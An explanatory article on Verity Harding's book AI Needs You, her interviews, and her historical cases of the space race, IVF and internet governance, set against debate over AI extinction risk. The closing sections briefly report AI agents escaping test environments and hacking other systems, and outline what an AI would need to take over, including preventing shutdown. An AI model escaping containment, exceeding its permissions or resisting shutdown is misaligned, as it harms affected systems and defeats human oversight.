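# Verity Harding's interviews, podcasts and talks on AI Needs You

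## Who is Verity Harding, and where did she discuss her book?

Verity Harding is a British technology policy specialist who was the first global head of public policy at DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory. Princeton University Press published her first book, *AI Needs You*, in March 2024. It argues that citizens and democratic institutions should steer artificial intelligence, and that the history of earlier technologies gives reason to think they can. Harding has presented that argument in interviews and talks since then, most recently in 2026.

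Harding studied history at university and began her career as a special adviser on national security to Nick Clegg, Britain's Deputy Prime Minister from 2010 to 2015. She then spent about a decade at Alphabet, Google's parent company. At Google she ran security policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, including policy on encryption and online extremism. According to *Verity Harding*, a staff biography from the Bennett School of Public Policy, she co-founded DeepMind's policy, ethics and socio-technical teams. She also co-founded the Partnership on AI, an independent body in which companies, civil society groups and academics examine AI's effects on society. She now directs the AI and Geopolitics Project at the University of Cambridge's Bennett School and runs her own consultancy, Formation Advisory, which advises chief executives and public figures on AI strategy. Her most recent project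 there is Harding (2026), an essay anthology whose contributors question the idea that AI is an arms race between the United States and China.

### From politics to DeepMind, and the arrival of ChatGPT

Harding explained her move into technology most fully on Random but Memorable, a podcast from the password-manager company 1Password. Marshall published edited highlights of the conversation in *Who's responsible for AI?*. In government, Harding had worked on a bill to update the powers of the security services for the digital age. She did not name it, but her description fits the draft Communications Data Bill of 2012, which Clegg blocked the following year. The row over the bill persuaded her that the politicians responsible for regulating technology knew far too little about it, and that the country needed more people who could speak both "the political language and the technological language".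 After she left government and before she joined Google, Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American and British electronic surveillance. Her new job therefore involved a good deal of explaining online privacy and civil liberties to politicians.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Harding got to know its co-founder Demis Hassabis through the acquisition. She came to think that AI would make every policy subject she cared about "immeasurably better or worse". She also expected a quieter life, since nobody was talking about AI, but she didn't get one. Hassabis offered her the job from a car on the way to his flight to South Korea, where DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Harding describes herself as one of DeepMind's really early employees. That description fits its policy work better than the company as a whole, which was more than five years old when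 she joined.

When Harding began writing the book, press interest in AI had dipped a little. She told the podcast's host, Michael Fey, that she had finished or nearly finished the manuscript by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People in the field already knew what such systems could do, she said, but the public reaction surprised them. She did not have to change much, because the manuscript already covered generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) and the danger that deepfakes pose to democracy, a danger she felt politicians had been slow to take up. She added more on ChatGPT, mainly because it saved her from explaining generative AI from scratch.

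The University of Cambridge's *Verity Harding*, a biography written before the book's launch, gives the publication date as 12 March 2024, more than fifteen months after ChatGPT appeared. If her recollection is right, the book is not a response to the AI boom that made it so timely. Its historical argument does not depend on any particular model, but its first-hand picture of the technology comes largely from 2022 or earlier, and the subject interviewers have been asking her about has changed enormously since.

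When Taylor Bledsoe, the teenage host of the podcast Aiming for the Moon, asked which books had influenced her, Harding said that *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which she read at school, had drawn her towards studying the past. Her model for *AI Needs You* was *These Truths*, a one-volume history of the United States in which the Harvard historian Jill Lepore uses the past to explain present troubles. Harding gave Fey a slightly sharper reason for using history, saying that the technology industry is not known for its humility and likes to believe that everything it does is a first.

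### The book's argument in brief

The Next Big Idea Club asks authors to boil their books down to a handful of insights, and Harding, in *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, offered five:

1. All technology is political, because politics and culture decide whose work gets funded and how society receives and regulates the results.
2. Human beings build AI, so it will reflect human flaws. Harding is comfortable with AI recommending a television show and much more nervous about an AI doctor or lawyer.
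3. The past has a lot to teach. The book's three cases are the space race, IVF and the internet.
4. That history gives grounds for hope, since societies have managed great change peacefully before.
5. "AI needs you": if politics and culture shape the technology, everyone has a role, which starts with having an opinion and expressing it.

According to the description of her New Books Network interview, *Verity Harding, "AI Needs You"* (2024), Harding also hopes for AI that is peaceful in intent, accepts limits, puts purpose before profit, and is rooted in public trust.

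Harding's argument depends mostly on the first point. If funding and regulation made no difference to how a technology turned out, the historical cases would be of only historical interest and the closing appeal would be pointless. The doubtful step is from the first point to the fifth. A society can shape a technology through a few ministries, funders and firms while most people's opinions count for very little, so the fact that society decides does not by itself mean that you do. Harding needs the cases in the middle to show that the public had a real effect.

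### The appearances

Harding began promoting the book before publication, with a New Books Network interview on 1 March 2024, and was busiest that month. On 14 March she gave a lunchtime talk, which the London members' network Pi Capital announced in its *AI Needs You* (2024), and in the evening she spoke at Waterstones in Cambridge with the economist Diane Coyle. C2D3's *Cambridge Festival* (2024) lists the evening event as part of the city's festival. The longest March interview with a known running time is The Prof G Pod's *Conversation with Verity Harding* (2024), a 53-minute conversation with the business commentator Scott Galloway. The 1Password interview came out a few days later as Random but Memorable's *Change Future Banter Rating with Verity Harding* (2024).

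In April Princeton University Press (2024) advertised a RamsayTalk, a live event where Harding would explain why AI needs us and then talk with Diana Fox Carney, an expert on net-zero policy. Harding also returned to her former employer for Talks at Google's *AI Needs You* (2024), which a video index lists under 18 April and her consultancy lists under May. Her episode of *Generative Now*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Lightspeed, is undated, but the episodes on either side discuss products that were new in March 2024, which suggests about April. On 9 June she spoke with the AI ethics researcher Kerry McInerney, but the notice from Princeton University Press (2024) names neither the venue nor the festival, which remains unidentified.

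The main record of the later broadcasts is a list of media appearances on Formation Advisory's website. A 2026 appearance has its own page, *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, from the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of the Boston Consulting Group. Three more items are undated: *Verity Harding at CogX*, a notice from the publisher, Princeton University Press, about a technology festival; a one-line entry from the Melbourne radio station 3RRR; and *Verity Harding in conversation about the future of AI*, an author interview in the book trade magazine The Bookseller.

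| Date | Appearance | Interviewer and format | What survives in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2024 | New Books Network | Interviewer not named; podcast, 33 minutes | Description |
| 14 March 2024 | Pi Capital | Lunchtime talk | Announcement |
| 14 March 2024 | Cambridge Festival | Diane Coyle; bookshop event | Short account |
| 21 March 2024 | The Prof G Pod | Scott Galloway; podcast, 53 minutes | Description |
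| 26 March 2024 | Random but Memorable | Michael Fey, 1Password; podcast | Edited highlights |
| 10 April 2024 | RamsayTalk | Diana Fox Carney; live event | Announcement |
| 18 April 2024 (or May) | Talks at Google | Matt Brittin, Google; video, 32 minutes | Description |
| About April 2024 | Generative Now | Michael Mignano, Lightspeed; podcast | Description, chapter list |
| 9 June 2024 | Event, festival unidentified | Kerry McInerney; live event | Announcement |
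| July 2024 | DataFramed | Podcast of the training company DataCamp | Text of the interview |
| November 2024 | Life with Machines | Baratunde Thurston; podcast | Entry in a list |
| January 2025 | BBC Radio 4, PM | Evan Davis; radio, under six minutes | Entry with time stamps |
| January 2025 | LBC, Tonight with Andrew Marr | Andrew Marr; radio | Entry in a list |
| 23 July 2025 | Aiming for the Moon | Taylor Bledsoe; podcast | Full machine transcript |
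| September 2025 | BBC Radio 4, Today | Interviewer not named; radio, about seven minutes | Entry with time stamps |
| 2026 | BCG Henderson Institute | Nikolaus Lang; podcast | One quotation, description, chapter list |
| Undated | CogX | Interviewer not named; festival | Publisher's notice |
| Undated | 3RRR, Melbourne | Lilly Ryan; radio | One-line notice |
| Undated | The Bookseller | Author interview | One quotation |

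### What kind of evidence this is

Only three of these conversations are recorded in writing at any length: DataFramed, Random but Memorable and Aiming for the Moon. For most of the others, the written record gives the subject but not Harding's answers. Mignano's chapter list, for instance, includes advice for builders "Who Don't Want to Decelerate", and Lang's last listed question is what single thing Harding would mandate for global AI governance. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI Needs You* (2024) gives slightly more detail on the Cambridge evening, setting out the three historical cases and praising the range of her experience, but it doesn't report anything she said. The two isolated quotations, from BCG and The Bookseller, both concern the arms race.

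The longer texts also have gaps. 1Password promoted its episode by promising historical lessons from the space race to the internet. In the highlights that Marshall published, Harding says such examples make up most of the book but discusses none of them. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript of Aiming for the Moon's *AI Needs You*, repeating some phrases and omitting others. The worst break comes in the middle of her answer about Americans who distrust experts, one of the harder questions she was asked.

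Bledsoe very probably recorded that episode with Harding during the 2024 presidential campaign, about ten months before its release as Aiming for the Moon's *AI Needs You* (2025) on 23 July 2025. In it, he talks about growing up "amidst an election cycle" and mentions that he is preparing to interview Francis Collins, the former director of the US National Institutes of Health. The Collins interview, Aiming for the Moon's *The Road to Wisdom* (2024), came out on 23 September 2024. If he interviewed Harding before then, all three of the long texts come from roughly the first six months after the book's publication, and they cannot show whether she changed her mind as the technology advanced. Evidence for that would have to come from the 2025 broadcasts, the BCG episode and her own later writing.

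Nearly all the hosts had invited Harding to present her book, and several had a stake in the industry she was discussing. Fey ran user growth at 1Password. Mignano is a partner at the venture capital firm Lightspeed, whose series highlights "today's most exciting AI companies". Brittin was Google's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the region whose security policy Harding had once run. Coyle was Harding's colleague at the Bennett Institute, as the school was then called. These hosts had little reason to press her, and Fey asks five questions in the published highlights without disputing any of her answers. This does not show that Harding told hosts what they wanted to hear, since a call to put purpose before profit is not obviously welcome at a venture capital firm.

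Davis and Marr are professional political interviewers and might well have been tougher, but there are no transcripts of their conversations with her. Formation Advisory's list does not make clear whether they discussed the book or only the day's news. In the conversations that do survive, Bledsoe pushed hardest on whether her proposals could work. He asked how a country as divided as the United States could agree on anything as large as AI policy, and then how experts could help when so many people believe that experts are against them.

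## What did she say the space race, IVF and the internet teach about AI?

Harding answers such doubts by saying that democracies have coped with new technologies before. She made this argument at greatest length on the podcast DataFramed in July 2024, where she discussed the book's three cases in turn. She is more interested in the politics than the engineering. In her written summary of the book, she says she cares more about the treaty the American and Soviet governments eventually signed than about how their satellites compared.

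All three cases turned out tolerably well, so they can show that good outcomes happen but not how often. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on Harding's book and two others, the international lawyer Chesterman (2025) calls her decision to start with the Second World War somewhat arbitrary and notes that she writes mostly about the United States and Britain. Waqar Zaidi's history of aviation and atomic energy between 1920 and 1950, also reviewed in the essay, offers less hope, because campaigners wanted international bodies to take control of both technologies and the great powers would not agree.

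### Space: rivals who signed a treaty

Harding's account begins with John F. Kennedy competing with the Soviet Union in space. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, and about six weeks later Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a moon landing by the end of the decade. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries close to nuclear war. In September 1963 Kennedy proposed at the United Nations that Americans and Soviets go to the moon together. He died two months later, but the diplomacy continued under Lyndon Johnson and led to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The treaty bars states from claiming territory in space and from placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

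Her lesson for AI is that rivals can cooperate while remaining rivals. She rejects the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb and prefers this precedent. In her written summary, she argues that if Washington and Moscow could compromise under the threat of nuclear war, international tension is no excuse for not trying to cooperate.

The sequence of events is right, but the offer of a joint mission is weaker evidence than the treaty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, never accepted the offer, and Congress forbade NASA to spend money on a joint landing without its consent. Apollo remained a national programme, and the United States won the race in 1969. The two countries therefore cooperated while still competing, which roughly supports Harding's argument, though it's a more modest story than one in which a frightened president changes course.

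The treaty also required both sides to give up fairly little. A warhead in orbit costs more than one in a silo and is harder to aim, and the treaty still allowed the ballistic missiles both sides relied on, even though they pass through space on the way to their targets. Neither country was able to colonise the moon. But with AI, the capabilities most worth restricting are often the ones that governments and companies most want. The precedent therefore works best as advice to begin with uses that neither side values much.

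Another difference is that governments ran the space programmes of the 1960s, whereas two governments that agreed on AI today would have to make their own companies comply. Chesterman thinks the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, and he points out that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022. In 2021 the American government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, about what Google spent on DeepMind alone. Harding's premise that all technology is political partly answers this, since companies operate under laws that governments can change. It is harder to know whether governments will change them, and the space race offers little evidence on that.

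### IVF: the committee and the number fourteen

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Britain in 1978. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) reports that the public was delighted at first and then uneasy, partly because IVF left spare embryos that scientists wanted to study. The government responded by setting up a committee of inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock.

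Harding places the committee in 1984 and 1985, which is slightly late. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the Social Services Secretary, Norman Fowler, announced the inquiry on 23 July 1982 (Hansard, 1982) and published its report on 18 July 1984 (Hansard, 1984). If anything, the correct dates help her argument, because they show that the government acted earlier and the committee took longer than she suggested.

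Fowler described the members as doctors, lawyers, scientists, social workers and a theologian. Warnock thought it important that no doctor or scientist chaired the committee. She told BioNews in 2018, in *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14-day rule*, that opponents of embryo research would not have trusted the findings otherwise. The committee spent about a year gathering evidence. Cavaliere counts around 300 expert individuals and organisations that contributed, and 695 letters and submissions from the public.

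How much those letters mattered is unclear. The committee never published the evidence, Cavaliere notes, or explained how it had influenced the recommendations. That is awkward for a book whose message is that ordinary people's opinions count. The public's clearest influence came earlier: Fowler told Parliament that the government had set up the inquiry because developments in fertility treatment were causing public concern. Ordinary people got the subject onto the agenda, and a small appointed group then decided what to do about it. (Harding also recommends expert commissions as an answer to political polarisation.)

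The committee had to choose between people who believed that life deserves full protection from fertilisation and people who saw early embryos as clusters of cells with great medical promise. It settled on a cut-off. Members considered the fifth day after fertilisation, when the embryo begins to implant in the womb, and the eleventh, when it finishes. The developmental biologist Anne McLaren, a member, proposed the fourteenth. Around then the primitive streak appears, a groove that marks the start of the body's layout, and after that the embryo can no longer split into twins. McLaren said that if she had to name the stage at which she began being herself, it would be then.

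*Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*, an article on how to reassess the limit, traces the number to a 1979 report from the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare. Britain added a statute and a regulator to enforce it.

Harding says scientists objected that the fourteen-day limit was arbitrary and asked why it shouldn't be thirteen or fifteen. According to Cavaliere, opponents of all embryo research also called the limit arbitrary, but they concluded that if nobody could defend it, there should be no research at all. Three members of the committee refused to endorse its recommendations on research.

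Warnock's main reply was that everyone can count to fourteen and keep a record. She also denied that the committee had pulled the number "out of a hat", in a remark that BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) reproduces. She told BioNews that a cut-off defined by a stage of development would not have worked. Although people remember the number, the law also includes a developmental stage, since research must stop at fourteen days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first.

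### Did the limit cost anything?

Harding infers from this history that limits let research flourish, because scientists know what the law allows and the public knows that limits exist.

For its first quarter-century, though, the rule prohibited almost nothing that scientists were able to do. Before 2016 they could keep human embryos alive in the lab for only about seven days, according to Cavaliere, though Warnock remembered the figure as five. The philosopher Anna Smajdor, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, concludes that the limit had "little if any effect" on scientists' freedom. She wonders whether it was ever a moral constraint, or only a signal that some things were off limits.

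Harding's inference still holds, but in a different form. In the 1980s, the realistic alternative to the limit was a ban. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to give a second reading to Enoch Powell's bill to outlaw research on human embryos, and the bill failed only because it ran out of parliamentary time. Warnock believed that the fixed number of days was "the only reason" her committee's scheme got through Parliament in 1990. The limit helped researchers by making their work politically tolerable, and in exchange they gave up research they could not yet do.

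The research that followed was substantial, if not enormous. *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing from Britain's independent Nuffield Council on Bioethics, cites an estimate that patients donated more than 108,000 embryos to research between 1990 and 2019. A review for the briefing found 121 published British studies that used donated embryos, or three to four a year. Donations peaked at around 17,000 in 2004 and fell to 675 in 2019, perhaps because many researchers had moved to stem cells.

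The drawbacks of the fourteen-day limit began to appear in 2016, when teams in Britain and the United States kept embryos alive for twelve or thirteen days and then stopped because of it. The limit's effect on research is still hard to measure. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics found no study that had gone past fourteen days, even in countries that might permit it, and the embryos in the 2016 experiments did not develop entirely normally. But the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports fertility patients and embryo research, says the rule already discourages projects that would come anywhere near the limit.

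As soon as the fourteen-day rule began to limit their research, scientists asked for more time. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator that the Warnock Committee had proposed, backed an extension in November 2024. Researchers would apply case by case to go beyond fourteen days, up to 28, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The HFEA acknowledged that some people who accept the present rule want more work on the first fourteen days before the limit is extended. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council recommended a limit of 30 days, after public discussions that included a citizens' summit of 110 people.

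Only Parliament can change the law, and it has not done so. Warnock, who died in 2019, hoped it never would. In the Science Media Centre collection, Smajdor complains that the public heard about the benefits of the latest proposal from the scientists who stand to gain most. Norah Fogarty, an embryo researcher at King's College London, replies in effect that people want research into miscarriage and congenital conditions, and that this research requires later-stage embryos. The episode is mildly encouraging for Harding's case, because the limit Parliament set in 1990 has held for 36 years and the attempt to change it is going through the same kind of public argument that produced it.

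### What she takes from IVF for AI

Harding's example of a use of AI that a society might limit is live facial recognition, in which cameras scan a crowd and software compares each face with a watchlist. The comparison is good in an important respect, because a police force is an identifiable organisation with a budget and a chief constable, and a national law can bind it wherever the software came from.

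The comparison fits less well on timing. The fourteen-day limit was well beyond what embryologists could do, whereas police forces already use live facial recognition and would have to give it up under a ban. A closer equivalent to Warnock's rule would be a ban on something that nobody can build yet. Legislators can evidently restrict a technology already in use, since the European Union's AI Act has forbidden police to use live facial recognition in public places since February 2025, except for listed purposes such as finding kidnap victims or preventing a terrorist attack. But those exceptions leave room for argument, which the fourteen-day limit did not.

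Harding also defends the slowness of the process. Chesterman quotes her description of the book as a "love letter" to the painstaking world of democratic policy-making, and IVF is her strongest example of what that process can achieve. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act came twelve years after Louise Brown's birth, and a law that took as long after ChatGPT's release would arrive in 2034.

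The usual objection is that AI moves too fast for such slow legislation. Chesterman cites a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described in 1980. When a technology is new, it is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become difficult. Britain got round this in 1985, when the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority as a stopgap. It applied Warnock's limit for five years before the limit became law. This is probably the best defence of slow legislation in the case, because it shows that a limit can be put into practice before it becomes law.

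It is doubtful that a voluntary body would work for AI. Embryologists depended on research grants and their profession's good opinion, and a voluntary body could threaten both. AI companies depend on investors and customers, who may well reward a firm that ignores the voluntary rule. Slow deliberation was possible in the 1980s partly because embryo science was also advancing slowly. In the two years that Warnock's committee sat, the state of the art barely approached the limit it was discussing.

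### The internet: giving up control late

The internet began as an American government project, but the government withdrew from running it in the 1990s. In 1995 the National Science Foundation retired the publicly funded network that had been its backbone, and commercial carriers took over the traffic. That left the question of who should manage the domain name system, which turns a name such as a web address into the number of a machine. Somebody has to keep the master list, or the same name could lead to different places.

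Harding said the system had lived at a university. This was the University of Southern California, where Jon Postel, an engineer at its Information Sciences Institute, managed the assignment of addresses and top-level domains. Her account is slightly simplified, because by then a Virginia company, Network Solutions, was registering names ending in ".com" under a government contract. In 1998 the Clinton administration moved to put these functions under a new non-profit corporation, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). Companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments would all have a say in it, an arrangement its supporters call multistakeholder governance.

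The United States meant to give up its oversight of ICANN within about two years but kept it for eighteen. Other countries had long disliked the arrangement, and the Snowden disclosures in 2013 made it much harder to defend. They showed that the US government, which had asked the world to trust it with the internet, was using the internet to spy on a large part of the world. That October, the heads of the main technical bodies, including ICANN, called for ICANN's functions to become properly international. In March 2014 the US government announced that it would end its oversight, and the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016.

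Harding concludes from this that more people than ministers and chief executives should help make the rules for AI, and that democracies should restrain their own surveillance if they want anyone to follow their lead. The second conclusion follows more directly from the history. Snowden's revelations damaged the American claim to be a neutral steward of the internet, and a democracy that uses AI to watch its own citizens will have similar trouble persuading others to accept its rules.

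ICANN is a weaker model for AI. Everyone who uses the internet benefits from a single list of names, so companies and governments that agreed on little else had a reason to keep the system unified. AI has no such list, so a developer who leaves a multistakeholder body can go on training and selling models as before. ICANN's remit is also narrow. It never had authority over what Facebook or Google did with people's data, the source of much of the internet's later trouble, and its success with names is little evidence that the same method could have dealt with that.

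Participation in AI governance is also unequal. Chesterman, who worked for the UN's AI Advisory Body, reports its finding that seven rich countries belonged to all of the prominent international AI initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none. Within the United States, public concern was "no match for corporate dollars", according to a review of Harding's book in The New York Review of Books. Multistakeholder governance gives everyone a seat, but not equal staff or money. Harding is right that it worked for ICANN, but ICANN had a dull technical function, and the American government was in the background for most of the time.

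### Clinics, borders and open models

British embryo law depends on regulators knowing where embryos are. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics counts 107 licensed fertility clinics in 2024–25, of which twelve recruit donors for research. Researchers need a licence for a specific purpose and must keep records that inspectors can audit. Anyone who cultures an embryo past the limit faces up to ten years in prison. Warnock thought inspection had "more or less ruled out rogue practitioners".

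Software is much harder to inspect than a clinic. A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another, and copies take up very little space. The closest equivalent to a clinic is the large data centre, which is expensive, easy to find and necessary for training the most capable models. A licence could cover the data centre or the company that owns it, but only the country where the data centre stands could issue it. Britain could license its own clinics without other countries' agreement, but it could not do the same for most of the AI that its citizens use.

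Open models make this harder still. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anybody can download, run and alter the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers. Harding gave a guarded answer when the subject came up on DataFramed. Her own cases support different answers. The internet grew so quickly because anybody could build on its open protocols without permission, but IVF won public trust because it required permission. A regulator can withdraw a clinic's licence, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

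## How did she answer questions about extinction and an AI arms race?

Harding does not believe that AI will cause human extinction, and she thinks that describing AI as an arms race is harmful. Interviewers often raised both subjects. She also rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons that people tend to make when discussing either one.

### What she said about extinction

Her view predates the book. In *Beware the Squirrel*, a May 2023 essay for the newsletter Comment is Freed, she complained that ChatGPT had revived a fear she thought had retreated to the fringe (Harding, 2023). She had been hearing about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, since at least 2016. She said it would be easier to write something that scared her readers, "but I just don't think that it's true".

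Most of the essay is behind a paywall, but *Beware the Squirrel by Verity Harding* reproduces several passages. It was posted on a forum of the effective altruism movement, which Harding mocks in the essay. In the passages, she states flatly that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will not cause extinction. She asks those raising the alarm to explain how extinction would be possible "in the physical world". She does expect AI to be dangerous over the next decade, mainly because people will use it for jobs it can't do or for decisions that humans should make.

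She was milder in interviews. In March 2024 she told Random but Memorable that conversations about extinction were "very unhelpful" because they obscured more pressing concerns and the technology's exciting potential. Marshall quotes her as saying that at DeepMind she had wanted people to stop thinking of AI as the Terminator and see it as a tool, with realistic problems such as bias, accountability, security and safety. She added that she did not mean to play down AI's importance.

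On DataFramed that July she conceded more, saying that malicious use of AI against infrastructure deserves attention. But she said the danger of nuclear war had been far closer during the Cold War than any danger of extinction from AI is now. That comparison was fair in 2024, when the AI that people fear did not exist, whereas in October 1962 two governments had nuclear weapons and were ready to fire them. Still, somebody could agree with it and want to prepare for the more distant danger.

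Harding explained her view most fully on Aiming for the Moon, where she objected to an "overinflation" of AI's capabilities. She said warnings about a powerful intelligence taking over concern a future that is theoretical, unproven and disputed among AI researchers. She thought these warnings distracted people from present problems, led them to trust today's systems too much, and frightened them away from the debate.

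### The statement Demis Hassabis signed

Thirteen days after Harding's essay appeared, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It called for the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis, the chief executive who had hired Harding, signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names him with Sam Altman of OpenAI and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. (Hassabis is no longer a guide to who runs the company. The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?* reports that he is stepping aside to concentrate on longer-term research.)

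His signature makes the fear hard to dismiss as a fringe one, though it doesn't prove Harding wrong. The sentence he signed is more modest than the press release's headline, which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". It ranks priorities and gives no odds, so a person could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely. Fortune's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026) reports a view of that kind from the chief AI officer of Harding's old employer, who put the odds at "not zero" while disagreeing with a prediction of Elon Musk's. Harding had anticipated this argument in 2023, when she wrote that she didn't object to people researching a tiny chance of catastrophe, but did object to funders treating it as the most important problem in AI.

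Another response is that the companies profit from the story. Ball argues in the Prospect magazine article *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry imposed the story on everybody else. Harding came close to this view in 2026, when she said that the big laboratories gain power by presenting AI as so new and powerful that only they can be trusted with it.

That may well explain some of what companies say, but it doesn't explain the warnings from people who have left, who have less commercial interest in making them. Barber (2026) recounts in *The AI Race Has No Brake* that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days, a former Google DeepMind researcher warned that AI could "kill all humans", according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds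 to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026). In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) suggests taking such warnings seriously without letting them become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. This seems more sensible than treating the warnings as either sincere or self-interested, since a warning can be honest and still suit the company that issues it.

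### Do the warnings distract people?

Most of Harding's argument in the interviews is about how extinction talk affects its audience, and some of that can be tested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three online experiments in which they showed people different accounts of AI's dangers. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, according to a summary by DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich. Participants who read apocalyptic warnings remained highly concerned about present problems. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

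This is good evidence against the claim as Harding made it on podcasts. The experiments do not test the better version in her 2023 essay. There she wrote that attention to long-term risk is a zero-sum game because money for safety and ethics research is limited. Technology companies spend far more on building AI than on studying its effects, so independent researchers depend on governments and philanthropists. If those funders decide that extinction matters most, work on bias and accountability will lose funding.

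She is right that a foundation can't spend the same grant twice. But the total funding may not be fixed, since a donor who gives money to prevent extinction might otherwise have given it to malaria research, or kept it. Some research also addresses both near-term harms and catastrophic risks. For example, a method for stopping an AI agent from breaking into other people's computers is useful to people worried about fraud next year and to people worried about a catastrophe in 2040.

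### Do they make people trust AI too much?

Harding's argument about trust is the most original of the three. She told Bledsoe that if everyone says AI will one day be powerful enough to take over, people will assume it must already be pretty powerful, or at least able to handle whatever small problem they have. They then hand over decisions they should make themselves.

It's plausible that some people think this way, but she offered no evidence that they do. The warning could equally have the opposite effect, because people who think AI might kill everyone have a good reason not to leave it in charge of anything. People can also warn about extinction without exaggerating what current systems can do. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who works on keeping advanced AI under human control, puts the chance of AI causing extinction within a decade above 10%, but Barber notes that Hubinger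 calls the danger from today's models low.

People also trust computers too much when nobody is warning about extinction. Harding told Bledsoe about the British government's use of an algorithm to adjust school-leavers' grades during the pandemic. Ministers trusted it far more than they should have, although nobody had suggested it might take over the world. Extinction talk is therefore probably a minor cause of over-trust. Ordinary marketing and the systems' own successes seem more likely causes.

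### Do they frighten people into giving up?

Harding's last reason matters most to her book, which urges people to get involved. She said that frightened people tend to disengage, and that this would leave everyone worse off.

She has some support from people who want the public to take AI's risks more seriously. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues found that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, a pattern the team also found when it tested messages on 1,063 respondents.

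In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of American respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*). The following month, AP-NORC reported that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (AP-NORC, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

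AI was a newly prominent subject in that November's midterm elections, which suggests that fear on this scale did not make people stop paying attention. The law firm WilmerHale (2026) found in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on it. The AI policy publication Transformer (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

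The midterms count against Harding's general claim that alarm makes people withdraw, but they are more consistent with a narrower claim, closer to Trippenbach's, that people act on harms they can see. Candidates talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Extinction was not among the main campaign themes WilmerHale identified, and Transformer doubted that AI had decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The polls and results can't show whether the most frightened people were the ones who took part.

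### Were AI's capabilities overinflated?

Harding's complaint has aged badly as a judgement about what AI would soon be able to do. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. In 2024, many people would have taken a prediction of such results for hype.

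Still, an AI that can prove theorems is some way from one that can kill everybody. To do that, it would have to act against human interests, obtain the means to do harm on an enormous scale, and prevent people from stopping it. Proving theorems is not evidence that an AI would or could do any of these things. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check whether a proof is right. But the October results do undermine the assumption that very powerful AI is too far off to be worth discussing.

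Reports of AI agents escaping their test environments bear more directly on extinction. In his introduction to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, Sebastian Mallaby described OpenAI's admission that two of its models had escaped a test environment. By December, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. These incidents show that containment can fail at leading companies and that an agent can do harm nobody asked for. They also begin to answer Harding's question about the physical world, since hospitals and power grids depend on networked computers.

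The disclosed cases do not show that an agent could have defeated a determined effort to shut it down, or that it was pursuing anything as ambitious as a takeover. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, discusses an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Harding acknowledged a similar danger on DataFramed, but she was talking about malicious people using AI to attack infrastructure, whereas in the disclosed cases the agents broke out during the companies' own tests.

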